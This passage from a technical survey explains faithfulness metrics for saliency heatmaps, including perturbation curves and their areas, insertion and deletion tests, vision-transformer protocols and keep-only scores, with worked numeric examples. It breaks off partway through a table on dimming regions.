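# Faithfulness metrics for saliency heatmaps: perturbation tests, areas under the curve, coarse ground truth and majority voting

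## Heatmaps, faithfulness and how methods are ranked

A saliency heatmap, or heatmap for short, scores each part of an input by its importance to a model's output. The parts may be the pixels or square patches of a photograph, the words of a text or the moments of a sound recording, and software usually displays the scores as colours laid over the input. An explanation method is a procedure that produces heatmaps. *Saliency Cards* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a procedure that takes an input, a model and a target label, and computes how much each feature of the input influences the model's output for that label. The many existing methods can give different heatmaps for the same model and input. Researchers choose between them using faithfulness metrics, which are numerical tests of how well a heatmap reflects what the model's output depends on.

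*Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) uses heatmaps to examine a network that classifies hand signs in images. Each heatmap is a grid of 14 × 14 cells, and each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels, which is fine enough to pick out the hand but too coarse to separate individual fingers. Grad-CAM produced maps that covered the whole hand and a little of the area around it, while Grad-CAM++, a closely related method, produced compact maps that ended at the fingers.

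Heatmaps for audio assign scores along the time axis. Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, made heatmaps for a detector that separates genuine recordings of speech from synthetic ones. For one genuine recording, the method DeepSHAP put its high scores mainly on the stretches without speech, while GradientSHAP put them on the speech. The two maps therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the detector relies on the voice. Even an accurate map shows only where the evidence lies, not what the model detects there. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, aims to address this shortcoming with other kinds of explanation.

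### Families of explanation methods

**Gradient-based methods** use the derivative of the output with respect to the input or to a layer inside the network, that is, how much the output would move if that quantity changed slightly. Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a convolutional layer, which are grids of activations that each respond to some visual pattern. It averages the gradient over each grid to get a weight, adds the grids together with those weights and sets negative totals to zero. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, write this as

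$$\alpha_k^t = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{p,q}\frac{\partial y^t}{\partial F^k_{p,q}}, \qquad g^t = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^t F^k\Big)$$

where $F^k$ is feature map $k$, with $H \times W$ cells, and $y^t$ is the model's raw score for class $t$.

**Shapley-based methods** use a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The Shapley value of a part of the input is the change in the output when that part is added, averaged over all the orders in which the parts could be added. There are too many orders to try, so DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP approximate the value by comparing the input with reference inputs. DeepSHAP passes the differences in activation back through the network, and GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between a reference and the input.

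**Relevance propagation**, usually LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), starts from the activation of the output neuron and redistributes it backwards, layer by layer, keeping the total constant until it reaches the input. Each neuron's relevance goes to the neurons that feed it, roughly in proportion to what they contributed. In one version, which Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, describe, neuron $j$ receives

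$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_j a_j\,(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}\,R_k$$

where $a_j$ is its activation, $w_{jk}$ the weight of its connection to neuron $k$, $w_{jk}^+$ the positive part of that weight, and $\gamma$ a setting that favours positive contributions.

**Attention-based methods** apply to transformers, networks that split the input into tokens. Each layer has several parallel "heads", and each head computes a matrix of weights for how much each token draws on the others. Attention rollout averages these matrices over the heads in each layer, adds the identity matrix to account for the connection that carries each token forward unchanged, and multiplies the results across all layers. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight and drops the negative products before combining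 the layers.

### Class-specific and class-agnostic heatmaps

Grad-CAM's heatmaps are class-specific because its formula contains a class $t$. For a photograph of a dog beside a cat, setting $t$ to "dog" gives one heatmap and setting it to "cat" gives another. Rollout uses only attention weights, which don't depend on the class, so it gives a single class-agnostic heatmap. Pahde and colleagues describe the random logit test, which measures the distance between the heatmap for the original class and the heatmap for another class drawn at random. This distance is always zero for rollout.

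A class-agnostic map may still be useful when the image contains one object and the question is which regions the network used. It cannot explain why the network chose "dog" over "cat". In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish the question "Why Dog?" from contrastive questions like this, and criticize existing faithfulness metrics for mostly covering the former.

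Class-specific methods produce a heatmap for one chosen class. Grinberg and colleagues used the true class of each recording. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, instead use the class that the model predicts and hold it fixed while the input changes. The two choices differ only when the model is wrong, in which case a heatmap for the true class explains an answer that the model did not give.

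### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how far a heatmap reflects what the model's output depends on. It is separate from plausibility, which is how far the heatmap matches what people expect to matter. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that researchers kept confusing the two, and that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and will fail on some inputs. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets a stricter target for image heatmaps, which is to mark all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

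Chest X-rays show how a heatmap can have one of the two properties without the other. Many X-rays carry a small marker, such as a letter or a metal token, that shows which side of the patient is which, and its style varies by source. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a network to detect COVID-19 on a dataset of a kind common at the time, with positive images from scientific publications and websites and negative images from a single American hospital. A network can sort such images by their markers without detecting any disease. The trained network's heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the side markers, image edges and diaphragm, which makes them look faulty to a radiologist.

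To check whether the heatmap or the network was at fault, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one, which divides them by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by their p-values, none of these lowered the positive image's score by more than the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score by more. So the heatmap was accurate and the network was at fault. They measured this on only one pair of images, but it fits with the network losing half of its predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Someone choosing between explanation methods by eye might well have rejected this heatmap in favour of one that highlighted the lungs.

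An earlier study by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, illustrates how much a hospital's label can help a classifier. In their data, 34.2% of the X-rays from one hospital system were positive for pneumonia, against 1.2% from another. They trained a network to identify the hospital system, which it did almost without error for these two, and its heatmaps highlighted the metal token. Because those heatmaps explain the network that identifies hospitals, they show that the shortcut was available, but not that the pneumonia classifier used it. The token was also not the only cue. On average, 35.7 of the 49 regions in an image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues normalised the example heatmaps so that only the most influential regions stood out, and a reader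 relying on them alone would have missed most of what the network could use.

The opposite failure is a heatmap that people like but that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the better-looking heatmaps accompany the correct answers. It would therefore score well in a user study, even though all its heatmaps would be unfaithful.

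### Why there is usually no answer key

In the COVID-19 case the researchers could guess the shortcut and test it. Usually nobody knows beforehand what the output depends on, and there is no list of correct scores to compare a heatmap with. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with human annotations of the relevant region, because these record what *should* matter, so agreement with them is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

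On the brain scans that Akter and colleagues studied, their baseline network classified about 95% of pituitary tumours correctly, yet the highest-scored pixel of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the tumour in only about 7% of cases. The map may be poor, or the network may rely on something other than the tumour. The second explanation is a real possibility because earlier work on the same dataset had predicted tumour type from cues outside the tumour. Comparing the map with the radiologists' outlines of the tumours cannot show which explanation is correct.

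Even when every weight in a network is open to inspection, there may be no correct heatmap to compare against, because a heatmap reduces the whole computation to one number per part and the computation may not fit that form. For example, a model might report a cat whenever it detects an ear or a tail. If a photograph shows both, removing the ear doesn't change the output, and neither does removing everything except the ear. Whether the ear is "important" depends on whether that means necessary or sufficient for the output. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption that heatmaps need here, that the parts contribute independently of one another. A linear model, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, satisfies it exactly, so it does have a correct heatmap relative to a reference input $x'$, in which part $i$ contributes $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, though somebody still has to choose the reference. For deep networks,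 researchers use proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that different proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

### How researchers rank methods

Much of the choosing has been informal. Pahde and colleagues remark that researchers often compare heatmaps only by looking at them, and the users whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed had been picking methods by popularity or familiarity. The formal procedure replaces this with a competition. Researchers fix a trained model $f$ and a set of $N$ test inputs, make a heatmap for every input with every method, score each heatmap with a metric $S$, average the scores for each method $m$, and sort the averages:

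$$\bar{S}(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S\big(h_m(x_i);\, f,\, x_i\big)$$

where $h_m(x_i)$ is the heatmap that method $m$ gives for input $x_i$. The sign-language study did this over 200 test images and added a random ordering of the pixels as a control. On one metric, where lower is better, Grad-CAM averaged 0.081 and the random ordering 0.211. Such a control is useful because the raw number means little by itself.

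The ranking evaluates each method with particular settings. Grinberg and colleagues used 20 random genuine recordings as the reference for DeepSHAP and baselines of zeros for GradientSHAP, so the two methods that disagreed about speech differed in both their algorithms and what they compared the recording with. The ranking is also specific to one model and one dataset, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a method may be faithful enough on one task but not on another.

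A method's score does not measure how faithful any single heatmap is, which is what a doctor with one scan and one heatmap would need to know. The method with the best average may give the worst map for a particular input, and the order can reverse within a group of inputs. Akter and colleagues found a similar reversal when they scored Grad-CAM on two versions of their network. On a metric where higher is better, the new version scored higher than the baseline overall (0.78 to 0.73) but lower on one type of tumour (0.90 to 0.96), though they draw no firm conclusion from differences this small. Some scores, such as error rates, can only be computed over a set of inputs. In one of their tests, Grinberg and colleagues replaced the highest-scored moments of every recording with noise and computed the detector's equal error rate (EER), its error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses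 are equally frequent.

Researchers have taken four approaches to choosing the metric $S$. Removal tests replace the parts that the heatmap marks as important and record how far the model's output falls. Keep-only tests multiply the input by the heatmap, so that mainly the marked parts remain, and record how much of the output is preserved. When researchers know roughly where the evidence is, such as a faked stretch within a genuine recording, they can measure how much of the heatmap falls inside that region. A majority vote selects the heatmap method that ranks first on the most metrics out of several such metrics.

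## The case for removal tests: perturbation curves and their areas

A removal test checks a heatmap by changing the input. If the heatmap ranks the parts correctly, replacing the top-ranked parts should quickly weaken the model's prediction, and replacing the bottom-ranked parts should barely affect it. DeGrave and colleagues performed one step of this test when they swapped the side markers on two chest X-rays. A full removal test continues down the ranking and records the output after every step.

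Proponents argue that the result of a removal test depends on how the model behaves, not on what people consider important. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If a network has learned to recognise cars partly by the road beneath them, covering the road lowers its score for "car", so a removal test rewards a heatmap that highlights the road. A metric that compares the heatmap with a hand-drawn box around the car would penalise it for including the road.

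Removal tests also require no annotated images, and they work even when the model's weights are secret, because the tester only needs to run the model on altered inputs.

### The procedure

Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced an early form of the test, pixel flipping, in the same 2015 paper as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Each step flips one pixel of a two-state image to the opposite state. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs by replacing small square regions, in an order they called "most relevant first" (MoRF). Petsiuk and colleagues called their version deletion and added a companion test, insertion, which restores parts to an emptied image. Work on transformers usually calls removal in MoRF order positive perturbation, and removal in the reverse order, "least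 relevant first" (LeRF), negative perturbation.

The steps are much the same in all the versions that remove parts:

1. Compute the heatmap on the intact input, for one fixed class, and sort the parts by score.
2. Run the model on the intact input and record its output for that class.
3. Replace the first part in the order with the replacement value, such as black or random noise.
4. Run the model again and record the output for the same class.
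5. Replace the next part too, without restoring the earlier ones, and continue until a chosen share of the input is gone.
6. Plot the outputs against the share removed and compute the area under the curve.

The heatmap stays the same throughout the test. Two heatmaps that rank the parts identically get the same result, however different their scores are.

Let $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$ be the parts in order of removal, and let $g$ be the operation that replaces one part. The altered inputs are then

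$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\big(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\big)$$

and the curve consists of the outputs $f(x^{(0)}), f(x^{(1)}), \dots, f(x^{(L)})$. With the horizontal axis scaled to run from 0 to 1, the trapezoid rule gives the area under it:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \frac{f(x^{(k-1)}) + f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

Samek and colleagues used the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) instead, which is the average drop from the starting score:

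$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over all test images. If removal continues until nothing is left, all orders have the same first output and the same last output, so AOPC and AUC rank the orders identically. They can disagree when removal stops early, because the trapezoid rule gives the last point only half weight.

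A third measure combines the two orders. The area between the perturbation curves (ABPC) is

$$\mathrm{ABPC} = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{negative}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{positive}}$$

The difference is large when removing the lowest-ranked parts does little damage and removing the highest-ranked parts does a lot. More recent work calls this kind of difference the symmetric relevance gain.

### An example with four regions

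Suppose an image has four regions, and the model's score is 0.1 plus a fixed amount for each region present: 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B, 0.1 for C and nothing for D. The intact image scores 0.9. One heatmap ranks the regions correctly, as ABCD, and another ranks them CADB.

| Regions removed | ABCD, positive | ABCD, negative | CADB, positive | CADB, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
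| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **AUC** | **0.325** | **0.675** | **0.525** | **0.475** |

For ABCD under positive perturbation, the four trapezoids have average heights of 0.7, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.1, so the area under the curve is a quarter of their sum, or 0.325. The drops from the starting score are 0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, so the AOPC is 2.7/5 = 0.54. The AOPC for CADB is 0.38. The gap between the two removal orders is 0.35 for ABCD and −0.05 for CADB.

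All three measures give ABCD the best score, and the correct ranking always scores best for a model of this kind. Swapping two neighbours in the order changes only one point on the curve, the one between their removals. If the more important region goes first, that point is lower by the difference between the two contributions. For example, removing B before A raises the second point from 0.5 to 0.6 and the area by 0.1/4 = 0.025. Any incorrect ranking has at least one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair reduces the area.

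In this example, the positive and negative areas add up to 1.0 for both heatmaps, as they would for any order. Removing some regions and removing all the others leaves two images that together contain each region once, so their scores sum to 0.9 + 0.1. Since every order has a reverse, the average area over all orders is 0.5, which is the value expected by chance. CADB, at 0.525, is therefore slightly worse than a random guess, even though it ranks A second.

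When contributions are additive, the negative test adds no information to the positive test. It is useful because real networks are not additive.

### Insertion and its relation to the two orders

Insertion starts from an emptied image and restores the highest-ranked parts first, so a good heatmap makes the score rise quickly and gives a large area. For ABCD the scores are 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. These are the scores of the negative test in reverse, provided that both tests use the same replacement value, because restoring A to an empty image produces the same picture as removing D, C and B from the full one. Both areas are therefore 0.675. Petsiuk and colleagues used black for deletion but started insertion from a blurred image, so their insertion test is not an exact reversal of a negative test that uses black.

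*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) states a relation that looks stronger, in which the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area when both use the same replacement. However, its formula for the deletion curve keeps the highest-ranked parts at every step, so the curve describes removing the lowest-ranked parts first, plotted upside down. The relation therefore does not extend to deletion as Petsiuk and colleagues defined it.

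The four-region example doesn't show this distinction because its two areas, 0.325 and 0.675, happen to sum to 1. The difference does appear with the earlier model that reports a cat whenever it detects an ear or a tail. Suppose this model outputs 0.9 if either is visible and 0.1 otherwise, and the image has two further regions of plain background. If the heatmap ranks the ear first, the tail second and the background last, removing the ear changes nothing, and removing the tail as well drops the score to 0.1. The deletion area is 0.4. Insertion reaches 0.9 as soon as the ear appears, so its area is 0.8, whereas one minus the deletion area is 0.6.

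Deletion removes the top parts while the rest of the image is still there, so it measures whether the model needs them, whereas insertion shows the top parts alone and measures whether they are enough. Suppose a second heatmap ranks the ear first but the tail last, behind the background. Its insertion area is still 0.8, the best possible, because the ear is enough. Its deletion area is also 0.8, twice that of the first heatmap, because the tail keeps the score up until it is removed at the end.

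*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which presents an explanation method called HSIC, argues that deletion is a better test than insertion. It points out that deletion begins with the original image and first tests the model on pictures close to it, while insertion begins with a black image, far from anything the model would normally process. In its tests on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, sharper heatmaps did better on deletion and more spread-out ones did better on insertion, where the extra regions added useful secondary evidence. Starting with a black image is a real reason for caution about insertion, but deletion ends with one, so a curve that covers the whole range includes strange inputs in either case. Deletion and the negative test differ in which part of the ranking they test near the original image, which is the top for deletion and the bottom for the negative test.

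### Which direction is better

Whether a high or low area is good depends on the order of removal and the quantity on the vertical axis. Accuracy and class probability fall as the model loses evidence, while the error rate rises. Grinberg and colleagues plotted their detector's equal error rate, so a high area under positive perturbation was a good result.

| Quantity plotted | Positive perturbation | Negative perturbation |
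|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or class probability | low area is better | high area is better |
| Error rate | high area is better | low area is better |
| Drop from the starting score (AOPC) | high value is better | low value is better |

The column for negative perturbation also applies to insertion. The gap between the two orders, negative minus positive perturbation, should be large and positive for accuracy, and large and negative for an error rate.

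### An early comparison on photographs

Samek and colleagues compared LRP with two older methods. Sensitivity maps score each pixel by the size of the output's derivative with respect to it. Deconvolution sends the network's activations backwards through its filters to the pixels. They tested the methods on 5,040 photographs from each of three datasets: ILSVRC2012, which shows mostly objects, and MIT Places and SUN397, which show scenes.

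At each step, Samek and colleagues replaced a square of 9 × 9 pixels with uniformly random colours. They chose random values because they counted a region as relevant if destroying it in an arbitrary way lowers the score. They removed only 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of its area, because they cared only about the order of the most relevant regions. They repeated the process ten times to average out the randomness. In total, this took about five million runs of the network for each heatmap method on each dataset.

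LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. On SUN397, the curve for sensitivity maps fell below the one for random order. On MIT Places, with the same network, sensitivity maps beat random order, at least over the first steps. Samek and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. The network was trained on MIT Places, so its derivatives are less reliable on SUN397 images, which lie outside the training distribution.

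This result helped proponents of removal tests, because it showed that a method in use was no better than chance on some images. The test was somewhat unfair to that method, though, because a derivative describes the effect of a very small change to a pixel, and the test replaces whole squares with noise. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity analysis addresses a slightly different problem. A low score therefore means that the maps do not predict the effect of removing regions, but they may still describe the effect of small changes correctly.

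All five researchers had also helped to develop LRP. They deny that the test favours LRP, since removing regions has nothing to do with its rule of keeping total relevance constant, and they think their setup put it at a slight disadvantage. Still, researchers who propose a removal test or apply it to a new kind of network have often introduced their own explanation method at the same time, and that method has usually scored best.

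The experiment also showed that AOPC depends on the images as well as the heatmap. The values were higher for photographs of objects than for cluttered scenes. Scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, so removing regions in a random order does nearly as much damage as removing them in a good one. In a separate test on small images, AOPC rose during training as the network became more accurate, so a higher value on another network doesn't mean that its heatmaps are more faithful.

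### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced their two tests together with RISE, an explanation method that hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records the class score each time. A pixel's importance is the average class score over the images in which it was visible. They compared RISE with three other methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the class probability as the output.

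On the ResNet50 network, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME (which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one image), 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a method that slides a grey square across the image. The insertion areas were 0.727, 0.694, 0.677 and 0.662 respectively, which ranks the methods in the same order. Both tests also gave this order on a second network, VGG16.

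This agreement would be expected if both tests measured the quality of the heatmaps, but RISE builds its heatmaps by hiding parts of the image and recording the score, which is very close to what the tests do. Its lead shows that it predicts the effects of hiding parts of the image well. That counts as faithfulness by the proponents' definition, but it does not independently support the definition. The tests also do not always agree, since *Making Sense of Dependence* reports that RISE did best on insertion and HSIC on deletion.

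### Positive and negative perturbation for vision transformers

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, set out a protocol that many later papers on transformers follow. They used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and a vision transformer, which divides each image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. They made a heatmap for every image, then masked 10% to 90% of the pixels in steps, once starting with the pixels the heatmap ranked highest and once with those it ranked lowest. After each step they measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's first choice was correct. They then computed the area under each accuracy curve.

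If the curve plots accuracy instead of class probability, it doesn't change when the network becomes less confident but keeps the same first choice. For example, the probability of a class can fall from 0.9 to 0.5 while the class remains the first choice. For a single image, the first choice is either right or wrong, so the curve is smooth only after averaging over many images.

Chefer and colleagues' method combines relevance propagation with the gradients of the attention weights. Its area under the curve was 17.0% for positive perturbation and 54.2% for negative perturbation, compared with 20.1% and 53.1% for attention rollout. It therefore did better on both tests, but by only about one percentage point on the negative one.

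They also ran the tests with heatmaps for the true class instead of the predicted class. This should help a class-specific method, because accuracy depends on the true class. Their own method improved slightly, to 16.0% and 55.0%. LRP's scores were almost identical, which fits their observation that its maps hardly changed with the class on this network.

LRP, the winner in 2015, had the worst positive area of the six methods, at 41.9%. Chefer and colleagues explain that the usual LRP rule assumes neurons never output negative values. Transformers contain neurons that do, as well as connections that skip layers, and LRP can become numerically unstable when it passes through them. LRP's good result on a convolutional network therefore did not predict how it would perform on a transformer.

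The same three researchers applied the tests to networks that process both images and text in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), which introduced a method called GAE. They removed image tokens and text tokens in separate tests. For one of the networks, LXMERT, accuracy held up well after they removed more than 80% of the image tokens in GAE's order, lowest first. This shows that the remaining fifth and the full text were enough for most answers. The positive test checks whether the network also needed those tokens, and in that test accuracy fell steeply.

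### Why one order is not enough

*Token Transformation Matters* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) uses both tests to compare its method, TokenTM, with eight others on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. The table gives the areas from both tests and the difference between them, in percent, for heatmaps of the predicted class.

| Method | Negative (higher is better) | Positive (lower is better) | Difference |
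|---|---|---|---|
| TokenTM | 74.90 | 37.14 | 37.76 |
| GAE | 71.67 | 37.77 | 33.90 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 67.65 | 43.64 | 24.01 |
| Rollout | 64.88 | 42.89 | 21.99 |
| Grad-CAM | 61.24 | 47.32 | 13.92 |
| Raw attention | 58.46 | 47.17 | 11.29 |
| LRP | 72.62 | 72.14 | 0.48 |
| ATTCAT | 41.78 | 42.66 | −0.88 |
| Conservative LRP | 44.92 | 49.15 | −4.23 |

LRP ranks second of the nine methods on the negative test, ahead of GAE, but last by a wide margin on the positive test. Its two areas are almost equal, so removing pixels in LRP's order or in reverse has nearly the same effect on accuracy. The order therefore gives very little information about which pixels the network's accuracy depends on.

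ATTCAT, which combines attention with gradients, has the opposite problem. It ranks third on the positive test and last on the negative one, and its two areas are also nearly the same. Accuracy falls quickly whether pixels are removed from the top or the bottom of its ranking. The small difference between the areas shows that both methods are weak, while either test alone would have made one of them look good.

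The two areas add up to 144.76 for LRP and 109.44 for GAE, whereas an additive model would give every heatmap the same total. The cat model may explain LRP's high total. When the heatmap put the ear first and the tail last, both areas were 0.8, because removing either end of the ranking first left enough evidence at the other. If LRP spread its high scores over scattered pixels on this transformer, both halves of its ranking would contain enough of the object for the network to recognise it. Wu and colleagues don't test this explanation. LRP shows the same pattern on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, with areas of 42.55 and 41.29 in their study, and 43.49 and 41.94 in the study by Chefer and colleagues.

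A heatmap can also have errors that only one removal order reveals. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) compares a new method with GAE and finds almost no difference on the positive test, but a clear advantage for the new method on the negative test. GAE gives positive scores to the background and to objects of competing classes, such as a zebra when the target is another animal. If these scores are lower than the target object's, they don't affect the first steps of the positive test, and the prediction has already collapsed by the time the zebra is removed. The new method gives the zebra negative scores, so the negative test removes it first. This takes away evidence against the target class and helps the network keep its answer.

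### Recent uses

The protocol for vision transformers is still in use, with small variations. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, masked 10% to 90% of the pixels in steps of 10%, but used a random sample of 4,000 ImageNet images because the full 50,000 would have taken too long. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, started at 0%. The curve is highest at the start, so areas over different ranges can't be compared directly.

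For text, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, used the symmetric relevance gain to test heatmaps for Llama 3.1-8B, an open language model. They gave the model 350 questions, each with a passage containing the answer, and removed words or word fragments in both orders. Among other measures, they recorded perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text worse, so a more negative gain is better. Two random orders gave 0.003, close to the expected zero. Rollout reached −0.039, their own method −0.118 and AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, −0.126 with a margin of 0.01. The two leading methods did much better than rollout but hardly differed from each other. AttnLRP's result also suggests that relevance propagation can work on transformers, and that LRP's poor results on earlier ones came from its rules for particular layers, which AttnLRP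 replaces.

In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps for a model that gives written answers about images. They reported the likelihood of the model's original answer after deleting or inserting 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels, rather than an area, and scaled it so that a blank image scores 0 and the intact image 100. On captions for everyday photographs, their method had the lowest, and therefore best, deletion scores at all three points, with 71.0 after the first 5% against 76.4 for AttnLRP. On insertion, the leader changed with the share of pixels inserted. At 15%, TAM scored 23.5 and their method 14.4, while at 30% AttnLRP led both by less than half a point.

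On a second dataset, restoring the first 5% of pixels gave every method a negative insertion score, from −2.7 to −11.8. A few correct pixels on a blank canvas made the answer less likely than no picture did. This supports the objection that the early part of an insertion curve tests the model on inputs it was never meant to handle.

If a good area is what makes a heatmap faithful, as proponents argue, then one should train a network to produce heatmaps with the best possible area. Møller and colleagues do this with a method called Ra-NEM. They report better areas on average than with existing methods, and good results on several other measures.

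They also state a condition under which the best area guarantees the best heatmap. For every number $n$, take the set of $n$ parts that best preserves the output on its own. If each set contains the previous one, the ranking with the largest insertion area has the best set of every size at its top. Additive models always satisfy this condition, but others may not. Suppose that part A alone gives a score of 0.6 and that parts B and C give 0.9 together but only 0.1 separately. Adding only B or only C to A leaves the score at 0.6, all three together give 0.9 and an empty input gives 0.1. The best single part is A and the best pair is B and C, so no ranking can have the best set of both sizes at its top. The insertion area is 0.57 for ABC and 0.50 for BCA, so the heatmap that puts A first scores higher, even though removing A from the full input would leave the output unchanged.

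## The case for keep-only tests: multiplying the input by the heatmap

Keep-only tests rest on the idea that if the marked parts of an input carry the evidence, the model should give nearly the same answer without the rest. In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) introduced the explanation method of that name and two scores based on this idea. They wanted the scores to be an alternative to human judgement and to measuring overlap with boxes drawn around objects.

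Their test rescales the heatmap to the image's size and multiplies the two pixel by pixel. With scores between 0 and 1, a pixel scored 1 keeps its value, a pixel scored 0.4 keeps 40% of it, and a pixel scored 0 turns black. They expected even a good heatmap to lower the model's confidence somewhat, because some context is lost, so the best method is the one that lowers it least.

The test also takes little compute, requiring only one run of the model per heatmap, plus one run on the intact input that all the methods can share. On Samek and colleagues' 5,040 photographs, it would need 5,040 runs per method, whereas their perturbation curves took about five million.

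### The four scores

Let $y_i$ be the model's confidence in the chosen class for the intact input $x_i$, and let $o_i$ be its confidence in the same class for the product $x_i \odot h_i$, where $h_i$ is the heatmap. Chattopadhyay and colleagues defined Average Drop, the average share of the confidence that is lost, and Average Increase, the share of inputs on which the confidence rises:

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\, y_i - o_i)}{y_i}, \qquad \mathrm{AI} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[o_i > y_i]$$

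The confidence can rise when the multiplication darkens something distracting, such as an object of another class. Zhang, Torres and colleagues (2023), in *Opti-CAM*, added Average Gain, which measures the size of the rise as a share of the room left above $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{AG} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\, o_i - y_i)}{1 - y_i}$$

Input Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the predicted class stays the same:

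$$\mathrm{FidIn} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_c f_c(x_i) = \arg\max_c f_c(x_i \odot h_i)\Big]$$

*Posthoc Interpretation via Quantization* (Paissan, Subakan and Ravanelli, 2023) proposed this score for explanations that a network generates as a new image. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) applied it to masked inputs and reported it alongside the other three.

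Low values are better for Average Drop, and high values are better for the rest. Suppose a detector gives three recordings the following confidences of being synthetic, and classifies a recording as synthetic when its confidence is above 0.5.

| Recording | Intact | Multiplied | Drop | Increase | Gain | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 20% | no | 0% | yes |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0% | yes | 50% | yes |
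| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 50% | no | 0% | no |
| **Score** | | | **23.3%** | **33.3%** | **16.7%** | **0.67** |

Average Increase ignores the size of a rise, so it would be the same if recording 2 had risen only to 0.601. Average Gain takes size into account, but it heavily weights small changes near the top of the scale, where a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 also counts as a gain of 50%. Input Fidelity depends on the threshold, which Grinberg and colleagues set at the point where the detector's equal error rate occurs. With a threshold of 0.35 instead of 0.5, recording 3 would keep its answer and the score would be 1.

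### Dimming instead of removing

A removal test uses only the order of the scores, while a keep-only test also uses their size. For example, the earlier model with four regions had an output of 0.1 plus 0.4 for region A, 0.3 for B, 0.1 for C and nothing for D. Suppose dimming a region reduces its contribution in proportion.

| Heatmap | A | B | C | D | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
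| Proportional to the contributions | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 16.7% |
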